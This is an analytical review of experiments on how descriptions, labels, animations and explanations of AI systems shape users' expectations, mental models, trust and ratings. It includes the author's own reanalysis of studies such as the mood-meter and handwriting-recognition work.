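Companies give their language models names, such as "pro" and "mini", that suggest how well each one performs. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Michael Klesel and Uwe Messer let 365 people choose between a model labelled with five stars for performance and one labelled with three, though both were GPT-4o mini. They compared ratings only among the 173 people who also saw energy labels, which favoured the three-star model. The 68 who chose the three-star model were less satisfied afterwards than the 105 who chose the five-star model (median 5.33 against 6.00) and rated their model's quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The two groups wrote about the same number of prompts, of about the same length.

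Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, and those who gave up two stars to save energy may already have been harder to please with AI. A fairer test would compare everyone who saw the energy labels with everyone who did not, because the labels were assigned at random. The labels raised the share of people choosing a three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%. If using a three-star model lowers satisfaction by about 0.7 points, the group that saw the labels should be about a quarter of a point less satisfied on average (0.35 × 0.7). That difference would be hard to detect and to separate from any direct effect of the labels.

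In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six GPT and Claude models. They also randomly assigned each person a page that described the model either accurately or as a better or worse model from the same family. People then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms.

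Before use, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those with an undersold one. In the paper's account of the procedure, this first questionnaire comes before the page describing the model. If that order is right, the description could not have caused the gap. It may be a slip, since the rest of the paper treats the ratings as coming after the description.

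The gap narrowed with use. Morabito and colleagues write that it did not fully close, but they report no direct test of the remaining difference. A lasting gap would be striking, because the oversold models were weaker on average than the undersold ones.

The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used. How the model was described had no detectable effect on quality, but it did seem to change how people worked. When inventing acronyms, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, while those with an undersold one wrote longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. According to Kloft and colleagues, Villa and colleagues also found that expectations affected behaviour, with people taking more risks when they had high expectations of a sham AI.

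Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's ratings of a model correlated with how far they said it had exceeded their expectations (.47 and .50 on two scales), but barely with the quality of their work (−.01 and .11). This fits expectation-confirmation theory, but the comparison favors expectations. The same people gave the ratings and the answers about expectations in the same session, whereas GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only .30 with those of human raters. Such a noisy measure would predict ratings poorly even if quality affected them.

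### Comparing the three outcomes

| | Expectations before use | Ratings after use | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, sham feed slider | Not measured | Little or no change in satisfaction | No scored task |
| Kloft and colleagues, lab | Higher with the AI on, after either description | Higher estimated scores with the AI on, same workload | Slightly faster and more accurate, on weak evidence |
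| Kloft and colleagues, online | Leaned towards the AI despite a negative description | No task | No task |
| Von Felten and colleagues, AI mouse | Clearly higher | No reliable difference in workload or usability | No difference |
| Klesel and Messer, star ratings | Not measured | Lower for the three-star model, which users chose themselves | Not scored |
| Morabito and colleagues, model descriptions | Higher for oversold models than undersold ones | Gap narrowed, with no direct test of what remained | No detectable effect of the description |

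In the studies with a sham AI, people's belief that an AI was at work mattered more than what they had read about it. Two very different stories about a mouse raised expectations equally, and opposite descriptions of the letter-task AI left expectations much the same. Morabito and colleagues found that the content of a description mattered, but their page compared each model with others in its family, which made it clear to readers whether the model was a good one.

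Labeling something as AI doesn't always raise people's ratings of it. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarita Sridharan and colleagues (2025) on game dialogue, in which players rated a story higher when they believed a human had written it. People may expect AI to be better at speeding up a task than at telling a story.

### Why the studies disagree about ratings

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that AI placebo effects depend heavily on context, citing work by Jana Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2025) on an AI recommender in a complex management setting. That is probably right, but the studies differ in several ways at once, so it is unclear which parts of the context matter.

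Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the difference in results. In the letter task, the same people in the same session estimated higher scores with the AI on but reported no difference in workload. Kosch and colleagues also found no clear difference in workload, even though ratings rose. Von Felten and colleagues relied on questions about workload and usability, which people can answer without having any opinion about the AI. They may therefore have missed a belief that they would have found by asking people to compare their scores with and without it.

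Small samples may also have hidden some effects. With 28 people, von Felten and colleagues would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect on ratings as large as the one on estimated scores in the letter task. The chance would have been lower if they corrected for several comparisons, and they could easily have missed a smaller effect. But sample size can't explain the weak result of Hsu and colleagues, who had 762 people in their main experiment.

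Von Felten and colleagues suggest familiarity as another reason. People who have used a mouse for years know how one feels and may not need a label to judge it. This is plausible, but the label raised expectations despite this familiarity. Morabito and colleagues tested a similar idea and found no clear sign that experience with chatbots changed a description's effect on first impressions or on how they shifted with use.

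Whether people compare conditions themselves matters less than one might expect. Ratings didn't improve for the mice, and Hsu and colleagues found little effect on satisfaction in follow-up experiments with and without such comparisons.

Claims also differ in how easily people can check them. Someone using a mouse can feel at once whether the cursor moves smoothly, but a claim about a screen can be much harder to check. In *The Illusion of Performance*, Bosch, Welsch and colleagues (2024) had 18 people do a reaction task after hearing that their display had a higher or lower refresh rate (the number of times per second a screen redraws its image) than it really did. Von Felten and colleagues cite this study among examples of users seeing improvements with no technical cause. Whether people could catch such a lie depends on the refresh rates being compared. In *Monitor refresh rate impacts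 FPS video gamers' perceptions of display ‘smoothness’*, players could reliably tell 60 redraws per second from 360, but not 144 from 360.

People may not check a claim even when they can. Every post in the feed used by Hsu and colleagues showed its number of likes, so users could have compared the slider's position with the popularity of the posts. Yet the sham slider made users feel about as much in control as the working one did. One follow-up experiment also included a slider that was labelled only "Popularity" and didn't explain what it did. If people need to understand a control before they credit it with anything, this slider should have had a weaker effect. Using it multiplied the odds of feeling strongly in control by an estimated 2.2, compared with 1.5 for the explained sham slider. But the estimate for the unexplained slider comes from only 24 sessions, and its plausible range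 is 0.8 to 4.0.

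## How users form a partly correct mental model

Users usually start with what someone has told them about a system and what they already believe about similar systems. They then pick up hints from the interface about how the system works, and its behaviour seems to fit some of their ideas and conflict with others. Each of these sources tends to shape a different part of the mental model. A description can give users a rule they would never have worked out themselves. Users fill gaps in the description from past experience, often with ideas from another product. An animation can suggest a mechanism that may not exist. Watching a system in use teaches users much more about what it does than about how it works.

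### What a system does and how it works

A functional mental model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural one covers how it works inside. For example, a user of a puzzle helper who thinks "I get easier words after mistakes" has a functional model. If the user also thinks "it counts my last five answers and takes the next word from a list sorted by length", they have a structural model too.

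In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether ordinary people could learn the structure of a music recommender. They built an internet radio station that users could adjust with feedback such as "too mellow". All 62 participants had a fifteen-minute lesson on using it. Half had another fifteen minutes on how it chose songs, including how it identified similar artists from the words people write about them. Everyone then used the station at home and came back on the fifth day.

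Participants took a six-question quiz, choosing which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Each answer scored +1 or −1, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals ran from −24 to +24. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on the first day (p = .004) and on the fifth (p < .001). Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so people apparently learned much less from several days of use than from 15 minutes of teaching. Because the quiz was about actions and their results, the structural lesson evidently helped people make better functional predictions.

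People whose understanding improved most were also more likely to get the station working to their satisfaction. Understanding may have helped them steer it, but people who liked the station may also have experimented more and so learned more.

Using an AI system is a poor way to learn how it works, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of companion chatbots. Users correctly notice that the chatbot adapts to them, but may conclude that knowing them has changed it in a lasting way, as it would change a friend. In fact, the software feeds stored text back into an unchanged language model, and a timer triggers its good-morning messages. A user could misunderstand all of this and still predict the next message quite well. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure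 how many users make this mistake.

### Soundness and completeness

A mental model can contain false ideas or leave things out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes these two faults in explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it includes is true ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). The same terms can describe a user's mental model. For example, the belief that a helper gives easier words after mistakes is sound but incomplete if the helper also gives harder words after correct answers.

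The 2013 experiment gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs with a hundred decision trees, branching sets of questions about features such as tempo and energy. The soundest explanations showed some of the real trees, less sound ones showed a single tree that roughly imitated all hundred, and the least sound showed a tree with only one question. To vary completeness, the researchers listed more or fewer of the fifteen listeners whose tastes the recommender had used, and included or left out the recommender's level of certainty and an overview of the process.

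Kulesza and colleagues scored each person by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the recommender from the number of correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from the group whose explanations were both the soundest and the most complete. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, although very unsound explanations were more tiring to follow and made people trust them less. However, each group had only four or five people, and the score favours completeness because people who have read more facts can repeat more of them.

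More detail helps only if people can take it in. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment in which people given a detailed explanation all at once did not consistently produce better critiques than people given a summary. When people received the same detail in steps, they got through much more of it, with about as much mental effort as the summary took.

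People also resist giving up a mental model they already have. Kulesza and colleagues describe earlier research on a system that predicted whether office workers were free to talk. When the system's behaviour contradicted users' ideas about it, they often tried to make the evidence fit those ideas. Users may therefore hold on to a wrong first description of a system for longer than its author would expect.

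### Descriptions that predict nothing

A description of an AI system can include a lot of structural detail but nothing that users can check. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), 42 students did a practice job interview and later saw scores for how concise and how anxious their answers were. The researchers told them the scores came from an AI system, but people had scored all the interviews using the same method.

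Half the students read that a graduate student had built the AI with a decision tree and 150 interview transcripts. The others read that it came from Meta, used a deep neural network and had learned from 63 million news articles and over 100 interview transcripts. The descriptions also labelled the first model "Basic" and the second "Advanced", in case readers didn't understand the technical terms.

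Students who read the advanced description scored their own answers closer to the supposed AI's scores (p = .007), changed their earlier scores to agree with it more often (p = .004), and were more willing to apply its advice (p = .044). But they did not trust it significantly more (p = .269), and the difference in willingness to use it again was unclear (p = .061). The latter measure included an item on whether the system would improve their interview performance. So the description clearly affected how much students followed the AI, but there is less evidence that it made them expect to perform better in interviews.

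These results fit poorly with Kosch and colleagues' hypothesis that an expectation survives use only if the user has a fairly definite mental model. Neither description gave students any idea which answers should score badly, yet the advanced one still had an effect across twelve interview answers. Perhaps a vague expectation can survive when nothing definite contradicts it. How anxious an answer sounds is a matter of opinion, and an impressive source may be enough to sway someone who is unsure.

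### The animated handwriting recogniser

People also draw conclusions about how a system works from what they see on the screen. In the doctoral thesis *Visual cues*, García García (2017) asked 16 students to compare two programs that turned handwriting into typed text. Both showed the same handwritten page in Filipino, a language few of the students were likely to know, and each transcript contained eight errors. One program displayed its transcript all at once after a loading screen. The other highlighted the words in the last two lines of the page one by one while the typed versions appeared alongside, but this animation was unrelated to how either program produced its text.

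After two minutes with each program, 12 of the 16 students chose the animated one as the better performer. They said it had made fewer mistakes, or less serious ones, and nobody mentioned the animation. The students could win a £10 voucher for choosing the program that most others chose, so the main question was partly about other people's opinions. But only one student gave a different answer when asked for a personal opinion with no reward.

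García García then ran several versions of the comparison online. The table uses the thesis's study numbers and shows the answers to the question with the reward.

| Study | What was different | Animated program better | Plain program better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Original comparison, in the lab | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Same comparison, online | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | Program labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on | 11 | 2 | 3 |
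| 7 | Words lit up in random order | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | People first described how recognition works | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | Explanation matched the animation | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | Explanation did not match the animation | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 11 | Animated program made one extra error | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | Animated program made two extra errors | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Sixteen people is a very small sample, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The first three studies are much more convincing together. Across them, 35 people preferred the animated program and 9 the plain one, a split that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. The ratings people gave each program separately also favoured the animated one in all three studies.

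These people were judging a program's accuracy, so they were not crediting it with improving their own performance. But they judged quality from what they could see, as someone with sham support has to, even though the systems were equally good.

### Did the animation fit people's ideas?

García García rejected the explanation that people preferred the animated program because it seemed to read from left to right, like a person. In Study 7, the words lit up in random order, and 10 of 16 people still preferred the animated program, so García García turned to people's mental models instead.

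Before seeing either program in Study 8, people had to write at least twenty words on how they thought handwriting recognition worked. Their ideas were fairly good. Most described some form of image recognition, and most said the program compared what it found with stored examples. Fourteen of the 16 thought it worked letter by letter, although the animation went word by word. After writing this down, only 5 people preferred the animated program.

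García García suggests that the animation normally makes people more confident in the program by reminding them how recognition works. On this account, the question had already reminded everyone, so confidence in both programs rose and the animation had no further effect. This may be right, but it doesn't follow naturally from the idea that people are looking for confirmation, because someone who has just written down how recognition works should be more impressed by a program that appears to work that way. The question may also have made people compare the transcripts more carefully.

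The difference between Study 8 and the original online comparison is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .03 on a standard test). *Dataset for Seeing (Movement) is Believing* (Costanza, 2018) lists both as online studies from February 2017, but their participants were recruited separately, so the two groups may have differed in some other way.

Study 9 is the best of the set because it directly manipulated the fit between animation and explanation. García García made a second animation, which drew a box around each word and inverted its colours, and wrote an explanation of recognition to match each animation. Of the 64 participants, half got the explanation that matched their animation and half got the other one. All then explained in their own words how the program worked. The animated program was chosen by 21 of 32 people when the explanation matched and 10 of 32 when it didn't (p ≈ .01).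 Both animations and both explanations appeared in each half, so the halves differed only in how these were paired.

The result is good evidence that fit matters, but it doesn't show that a good fit raises people's opinion of the program. About the same share of people chose the animated program with a matching explanation (66%) as with no explanation in Study 5 (75%), while a mismatched explanation lowered the share to 31%. A matching explanation may have added little because people already had ideas that suited the animation, as Study 8 suggests. But a mismatch might also just confuse or distract people.

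Only three people pointed out that the animation contradicted the explanation. When asked whether the programs had worked as the explanation led them to expect, 27 of 32 people in the matching group and 25 of 32 in the mismatched group said yes. If people were comparing what they saw with what they expected, they seem to have done so unconsciously.

The thesis also combines the results for the two matching pairs. One of these pairs used the boxes and inverted colours, which García García had designed to clash with the ideas people expressed in Study 8. The combined figure doesn't show whether the effect was just as strong for that pair, which would mean a few sentences of explanation were enough to override what people already believed, or weaker, which would mean prior beliefs still counted. In the thesis, García García concludes that animation helps only when it is compatible with the user's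 mental model. *Seeing (Movement) is Believing* (García García, Costanza and colleagues, 2018), the journal article based on eight of the studies, has a more cautious abstract that describes the effect only as "related to" the mental model, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

### How many errors can an animation hide?

In Study 11, the animated program was worse than the plain one. When it made nine errors to the plain program's eight, 9 of 16 people thought it was better. When it made ten errors to the plain program's eight, 4 of 16 thought it was better, and only 6 correctly chose the plain program. The drop from 9 people to 4 suggests that a large enough difference in quality outweighs the animation, but with so few people, the drop could be due to chance (p ≈ .15).

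The amount of animation may also matter. In a three-way comparison with 48 people, 26 chose the full animation, 9 chose a version that animated only the transcript, and 7 chose the plain program. Seeing each handwritten word light up as its typed version appeared may have made the program seem to be really reading the page. But when people rated each version separately, their ratings of the full and partial animations did not clearly differ. The animated program kept its advantage when the animation's speed varied, with 27 of 48 people preferring it and 17 preferring the plain program.

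### An illustration of how chance confirms a model

In the first experiment by Kosch and colleagues, the shuffled words would have roughly fitted the sham helper's rule by chance. The example below uses invented numbers to show that such a fit proves little.

Suppose that each puzzle word has between three and eight letters, and the computer picks the length at random, with all six lengths equally likely. A player who believes that the game gives shorter words after mistakes fails an eight-letter puzzle. The next word has a 5/6 chance of being shorter, because five of the six possible lengths are shorter than eight. If it is shorter, the game will seem to have responded to the mistake.

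Now suppose that a truly adaptive game would give a shorter word 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the change in the odds that the game is adaptive:

new odds = old odds × 0.90 / (5/6) = old odds × 1.08

A player who started with even odds would need 29 of these apparent confirmations in a row to reach odds of nine to one, but a session of twenty puzzles contains only about three eight-letter words.

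A second eight-letter word after the failure is much stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.10 in the adaptive game and 1/6 in the random one, so it multiplies the odds that the game is adaptive by 0.6. That offsets between six and seven confirmations, but it happens only one time in six in the random game.

Over a whole session, the pattern depends on how often people fail at each length. Say the chance of failing rises in equal steps from zero for three letters to one half for eight. Then the random game produces this pattern:

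| | Next word shorter | Next word longer | Same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a failure | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| After a success | 35% | 48% | 17% |

A player who kept careful records would identify this pattern correctly, and their only mistake would be thinking that the game was reacting to them. More practice wouldn't correct that mistake, because a longer record would show the same pattern more clearly.

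### More understanding without better ratings

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improving people's mental model of a system, by teaching them how it works, is enough to make them rate it more highly. In the study, 48 people wrote a cover letter using an AI tool that suggested how to continue their text. Half watched a four-minute video on what the tool did and how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produced the suggestions, how the tool filtered them and how the user's own text affected them. The researchers made the tool insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

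People who saw the longer video did better on questions about the tool's inner workings. They also rated the tool moderately easier to use (by 0.6 of a standard deviation), but this difference was significant only before the researchers corrected for testing five kinds of rating. The two groups did not differ clearly in their ratings of the quality of their letters, their control over the writing, their sense that the letter was their own, or the tool's usefulness. Of these measures, usefulness is the closest to crediting the tool with better performance. With 24 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on any of these four ratings.

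People who had seen the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained slightly more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that understanding the tool may have led people to trust it too much. A smaller share of that group were native English speakers (42% against 67%), but the researchers found no clear sign that this explained the difference. In a pilot with eight people, however, the better-informed group accepted about half as large a share of faulty suggestions as the other group, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

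In the handwriting studies, a few sentences of explanation changed which program people preferred, while here several minutes of accurate teaching barely affected ratings. This may be because the explanations differed in what they helped people predict. An explanation of handwriting recognition either matched what people then saw or didn't. Knowing that a language model writes suggestions and a filter removes some of them doesn't help anyone predict which suggestion will contain a mistake. People might even mistake the filter for a form of proofreading. Both groups could find the mistakes by reading, and the interviews suggest that they chose suggestions mainly for style and relevance, which they could judge without knowing how the tool worked.

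### Which parts have to be right?

A user can be wrong about most of a system and still make predictions that using it could disprove. Suppose a puzzle helper chooses each word, and one player thinks it counts mistakes while another thinks it times answers. After a long, failed attempt, both expect a shorter word and should be surprised by a longer one. The difference between their theories matters only when it leads them to expect different words, such as after a quick mistake.

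Users need to know what observable change triggers the adaptation, what it affects, in which direction and how soon. "Easier words when you are stressed" specifies the response, but most people can't reliably observe their own stress. "A neural network trained on 63 million articles" specifies neither a trigger nor a response. A sound functional model of one response is therefore more useful for testing an expectation than a nearly complete structural model that leaves out when the response should occur.

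Users also need a rough idea of what would happen without the system, but descriptions of the system rarely include this. Users who lack this baseline can be more likely to credit the system wrongly if they have a definite mental model of it. For example, a player who knows the helper's supposed rule will notice when a short word follows a failure and count it as proof, whereas a player with only a vague idea of the helper might not notice.

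The "semi-accurate" model that Kosch and colleagues need can make an expectation feel confirmed without being good enough to test it. The player in the illustration could test it by deliberately failing a three-letter word. A random game would follow with another three-letter word one time in six. If an adaptive game would do so 90% of the time, seeing one multiplies the odds that the game is adaptive by 5.4, which is as much evidence as about 22 ordinary confirmations. But people who are trying to do well have little reason to give up an easy puzzle.

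## When seeing the workings raises or lowers the rating

Seeing more of a system's workings gives users more chances to find that it behaves as they expected, or that it doesn't. Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied both effects with the E-meter, a web page that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. The E-meter didn't help users do a task, so they were rating how well the system did, not how much it improved their own performance.

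### The mood meter

The E-meter estimated a writer's mood by adding up weights for individual words. Springer and Whittaker trained it on 6,249 short entries by 164 people, who wrote about their daily experiences and rated their moods. It used the 600 words that best predicted those ratings. It was not very accurate, explaining about a quarter of the variation in mood, with an average error of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike today's language models, it ignored context, so it counted "thrilled" as positive even in "I was not thrilled".

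The document-level version showed only a gauge, which became fuller and greener as the writing became more positive. The word-level version had the same gauge but also coloured the words, from green for positive to red for negative. The colours came from the model's weights, so they showed nearly everything about how the model reached its score.

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) recruited 100 people online and analyzed data from 74 of them. Participants first watched both versions respond to filler text in Latin and said how accurate each would be for them. They expected the word-level version to be slightly more accurate (4.57 against 4.24, p = .022). Each person then wrote about an emotional experience using one version, and repeated the exercise with the other.

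After use, the accuracy ratings no longer clearly differed (p = .24). When asked which version they would rather use again, 37 people chose the word-level version and 37 chose the other. Springer and Whittaker conclude that people retracted their initial judgement. That may be too strong, because the initial gap was only a third of a point, and an even split among 74 people is compatible with anywhere from about 39% to 61% of such users preferring the word-level version. But the more transparent version is unlikely to have a large, lasting advantage.

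Thirteen people said that the colours were distracting, although scores on a workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the versions (p = .95). The colours also exposed mistakes. One person rejected the word-level version because it had marked "isolated" as unimportant, even though that word expressed the most negative thought in the text. The plain gauge would have hidden the same mistake.

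About nine of the 37 people who chose the plain gauge did so because they thought it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which ignored context. People could have found this out by retyping a passage with the words in a different order, which would have left the score unchanged. They seem to have assumed that the plain gauge worked in some cleverer way because they had seen the other version colour individual words. However, this evidence comes from reasons people wrote after choosing, and the researchers didn't ask all 74 people whether they thought each version understood context.

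### When the score surprised people

In a companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), Springer and Whittaker gave each of 41 people only one version. After writing, people answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 7: how positive their text was, and how positive the meter had rated it. The researchers call the difference between these two answers expectation violation. Someone who felt their writing was strongly negative (1) but thought the meter had rated it slightly negative (3) would score 2. The "expectation" is the writer's own opinion of the text, not a forecast made before using the meter.

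Among people who saw only the gauge, expectation violation correlated at −.90 with ratings of the meter's accuracy. This is unsurprising, because saying the meter was three points off is almost the same as saying it was inaccurate. But when people saw coloured words, the correlation was only −.18 and not clearly different from zero.

The researchers fitted an equation to these ratings. Let V be the expectation violation, and let W be 1 for people with coloured words and 0 for everyone else. The published table appears to have swapped the estimates for V and W, since each fits the other's p value. Swapping them back gives

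accuracy rating = 6.99 − 1.41V − 1.74W + 1.06WV

which implies these average ratings:

| Gap between the writer's view and the meter's | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 point | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 points | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Disclosure lowered the rating when the meter roughly agreed with the writer and raised it when the meter was far off. The two lines cross where the meter and the writer differ by about 1.6 points, or 1.3 if the published table is right. With only 41 people, the crossing point is very uncertain, and the evidence that the slopes differ is moderate (p = .022). *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), a shorter report by Springer and Whittaker on the same people, describes the colours as having "compressed" the ratings.

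### Why the colours had both effects

Springer and Whittaker think that the colours reassured people who were surprised by the score. Surprised people who saw no colours had no idea what had gone wrong, and a couple guessed that the meter was responding to their typing speed. The researchers also interviewed twelve students. One had seen only the gauge at first and called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the colours, the student made excuses for the meter, explaining that it had rated a friend's arrest as partly positive because it scored the words "my best friend" as positive.

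People who already thought the meter was working needed less reassurance, and the colours showed them word ratings they disagreed with. "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green," one wrote. For others, the colours contradicted a simple theory of how the meter worked. One student had assumed that the score was just a ratio of positive to negative words. Another noticed that a mostly green passage had a slightly negative score, and only later realised that a single strong word like "upset" could outweigh several mild ones.

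Even correct information could make the meter look wrong. Several students couldn't understand why it treated "I" as slightly negative, though psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. Springer and Whittaker also draw on theories of conversation, according to which people explain themselves when something unexpected has happened. An unneeded explanation may therefore suggest that something is wrong.

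A simpler possibility is that people averaged over everything they saw. With the gauge alone, they had one verdict to judge. With the colours, they also had many smaller verdicts, some of which looked right and some wrong, so their overall rating would tend towards the middle whatever the gauge showed. Suppose people rate the accuracy of the colours at m, give that a weight of k and give the gauge the remaining weight:

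rating with colours = (1 − k)(6.99 − 1.41V) + km

The formula reproduces the right-hand column of the table if k is about 0.75 and m is about 4.7. The match isn't evidence for averaging, because with two adjustable numbers the formula could reproduce any straight line. But it means the ratings alone can't show whether anyone was reassured. Researchers could find out by asking people to rate the gauge and the colours separately. If people were only averaging, the colours shouldn't change the gauge's rating.

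Showing more details also makes it more likely that at least one will look wrong. Suppose a user reads twenty coloured words and has a 95% chance of finding each word's colour plausible. If these judgements are independent, the chance that every colour looks right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Almost two-thirds of users would see at least one apparent mistake, even if they all agreed with the final score.

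### Explaining a disappointing grade

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) found a similar interaction in an online course where students graded each other's essays. The software adjusted each grade for how harsh and reliable the graders were. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see only their final grade, the grade with a paragraph about the adjustment, or the grade with that paragraph and each grader's unadjusted grade. Students had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted their expectations as violated if they had given themselves a grade more than two points above the one they received.

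The students then answered four questions about how well they understood the calculation, how fair and accurate the grading was, and how far they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6:

| | Grade only | Grade and explanation | Grade, explanation and individual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade well below the student's own | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
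| Other students | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec concluded that some explanation restores trust among disappointed students, but too much destroys it again. The interaction between the amount of explanation and disappointment was significant (p = .035), but the paper doesn't directly compare disappointed students across the three conditions. If about half the students in each condition were disappointed, I estimate that neither the rise in trust from 3.02 to 3.72 with some explanation (p ≈ .08) nor the fall to 2.77 with more (p ≈ .03) is conclusive, though the evidence of harm is slightly stronger.

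Kizilcec also concluded that the explanation didn't affect students who got roughly the grade they expected, but their average trust was about half a point lower with it than without it. That drop may be due to chance, but it accounts for about two-fifths of how much the gap between these students and the others narrowed. As with the mood meter, some of the apparent benefit of disclosure may come from satisfied people becoming less satisfied.

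The extra information differed in kind as well as in amount. The explanation presented the adjustment as a way of correcting for bias, which would have been reassuring even if the software had adjusted nothing. The individual grades did not reassure students in this way and may have drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. Students also said they understood the system less well when they saw the individual grades than when they saw only the explanation, so disclosing more had made the system feel less transparent. Because one of the four questions in the trust score was about understanding, an explanation could raise the score without making anyone think the grading was more accurate.

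### Too few matches, or too many

Neither Kizilcec nor Springer and Whittaker controlled who was surprised. Students who overestimate their essays, and people whose writing confuses a mood meter, may already differ from others in how they respond to explanations. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning both the surprise and the explanation.

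Researchers built a fake dating site and recruited 227 single people in the US. The site told everyone that it normally found five "Top Picks", according to *To explain or not?*, an article about the study from Penn State, where some of the researchers work. It then showed each person two, five or ten, with a message saying whether this was the usual number. People got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or none.

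Detailed explanations increased trust and perceived understanding when the site found more or fewer matches than the five it promised, while concise ones worked better when it found exactly five. This extends the earlier results to pleasant surprises, which Kizilcec had too few cases to study. It also fits the mood meter results, where people who got what they expected did better with less detail.

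According to the Penn State article, a simple explanation was enough when the site found ten matches, and people who got five didn't need one. This differs somewhat from the journal abstract, which is the better guide to the findings, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat them as exact rules. The study had nine conditions, with only about 25 people in each. It defined performance as the number of matches, so ten poor matches counted as exceeding expectations. People never met their matches, so they couldn't find out whether the site had chosen well.

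### People don't always look

Disclosure can expose an error only if users pay attention to what is disclosed. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, people were less inclined to check an explanation when the prediction matched what they expected. This may be why Kizilcec found at most a small drop in trust among satisfied students, who could skip the paragraph about grading. By contrast, users of the mood meter could hardly ignore its colours, which appeared on their own words as they typed.

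People may also overlook errors in an explanation they do read. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in AI systems' reasoning about moral situations. Their 800 participants often based their trust on whether they agreed with the conclusion, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. The mood meter's errors were much easier to notice because they concerned the writer's own feelings and were visible at a glance.

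In some studies, showing a system's workings made people think better of it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that specialists marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings gave a transparent AI an average trust score of 8.8, against 7.3 for an unexplained one. They trusted it slightly more than their own scoring (8.4), which the researchers took as a sign of misplaced trust. The amount of detail doesn't always matter. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who knew that an AI lacked a crucial piece of information agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Agreeing with a system isn't the same as rating it highly, but there was no sign that the longer explanations put people off.

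### Measuring perceived transparency

None of the mood meter experiments measured how transparent people found the two versions. Tested questionnaires for this now exist. The subjective information processing awareness scale (SIPA) has six items on how well people feel they can perceive, understand and predict what a system does with information. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) used it to compare two displays for a robot's eyes. The same 33 people rated both displays, which scored 4.9 and 3.42. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) introduced a separate scale for robots, partly because ordinary people may not divide transparency into the same parts as researchers do.

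Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item scale for how well people feel they can predict a system, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They also tested whether people who feel they can predict a system actually can. The system they used, much like the mood meter, classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. Two hundred people studied twenty examples, half of them wrong, and then predicted how the system would classify new sentences. Some saw the importance of each word shown by colouring, some saw a bar chart, and others saw no explanation.

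People who saw colours felt better able to predict the system than people who saw bars, although both displays contained the same information. They weren't clearly better at predicting it. Across all participants, the correlation between how well people felt they could predict the system and how well they did was only .05. However, an analysis that also allowed for other ratings and curved relationships found that people who felt more able made somewhat better predictions.

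Participants who saw a version with random noise added to the word scores made worse predictions but felt just as able to make them. In an earlier experiment with meaningless coloured shapes, people noticed when a system was less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that familiar material gives people false confidence, because they already have their own idea of whether a review is positive. Someone using a puzzle helper could be misled in the same way by their own sense of which words are hard.

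Colouring was also associated with lower trust than no explanation (p = .004). This resembles the mood meter result, but the analysis compared people with similar scores for perceived predictability and SIPA. If colouring increases trust partly by making a system feel more predictable, this adjustment removes that benefit and makes the overall effect look worse than it was.

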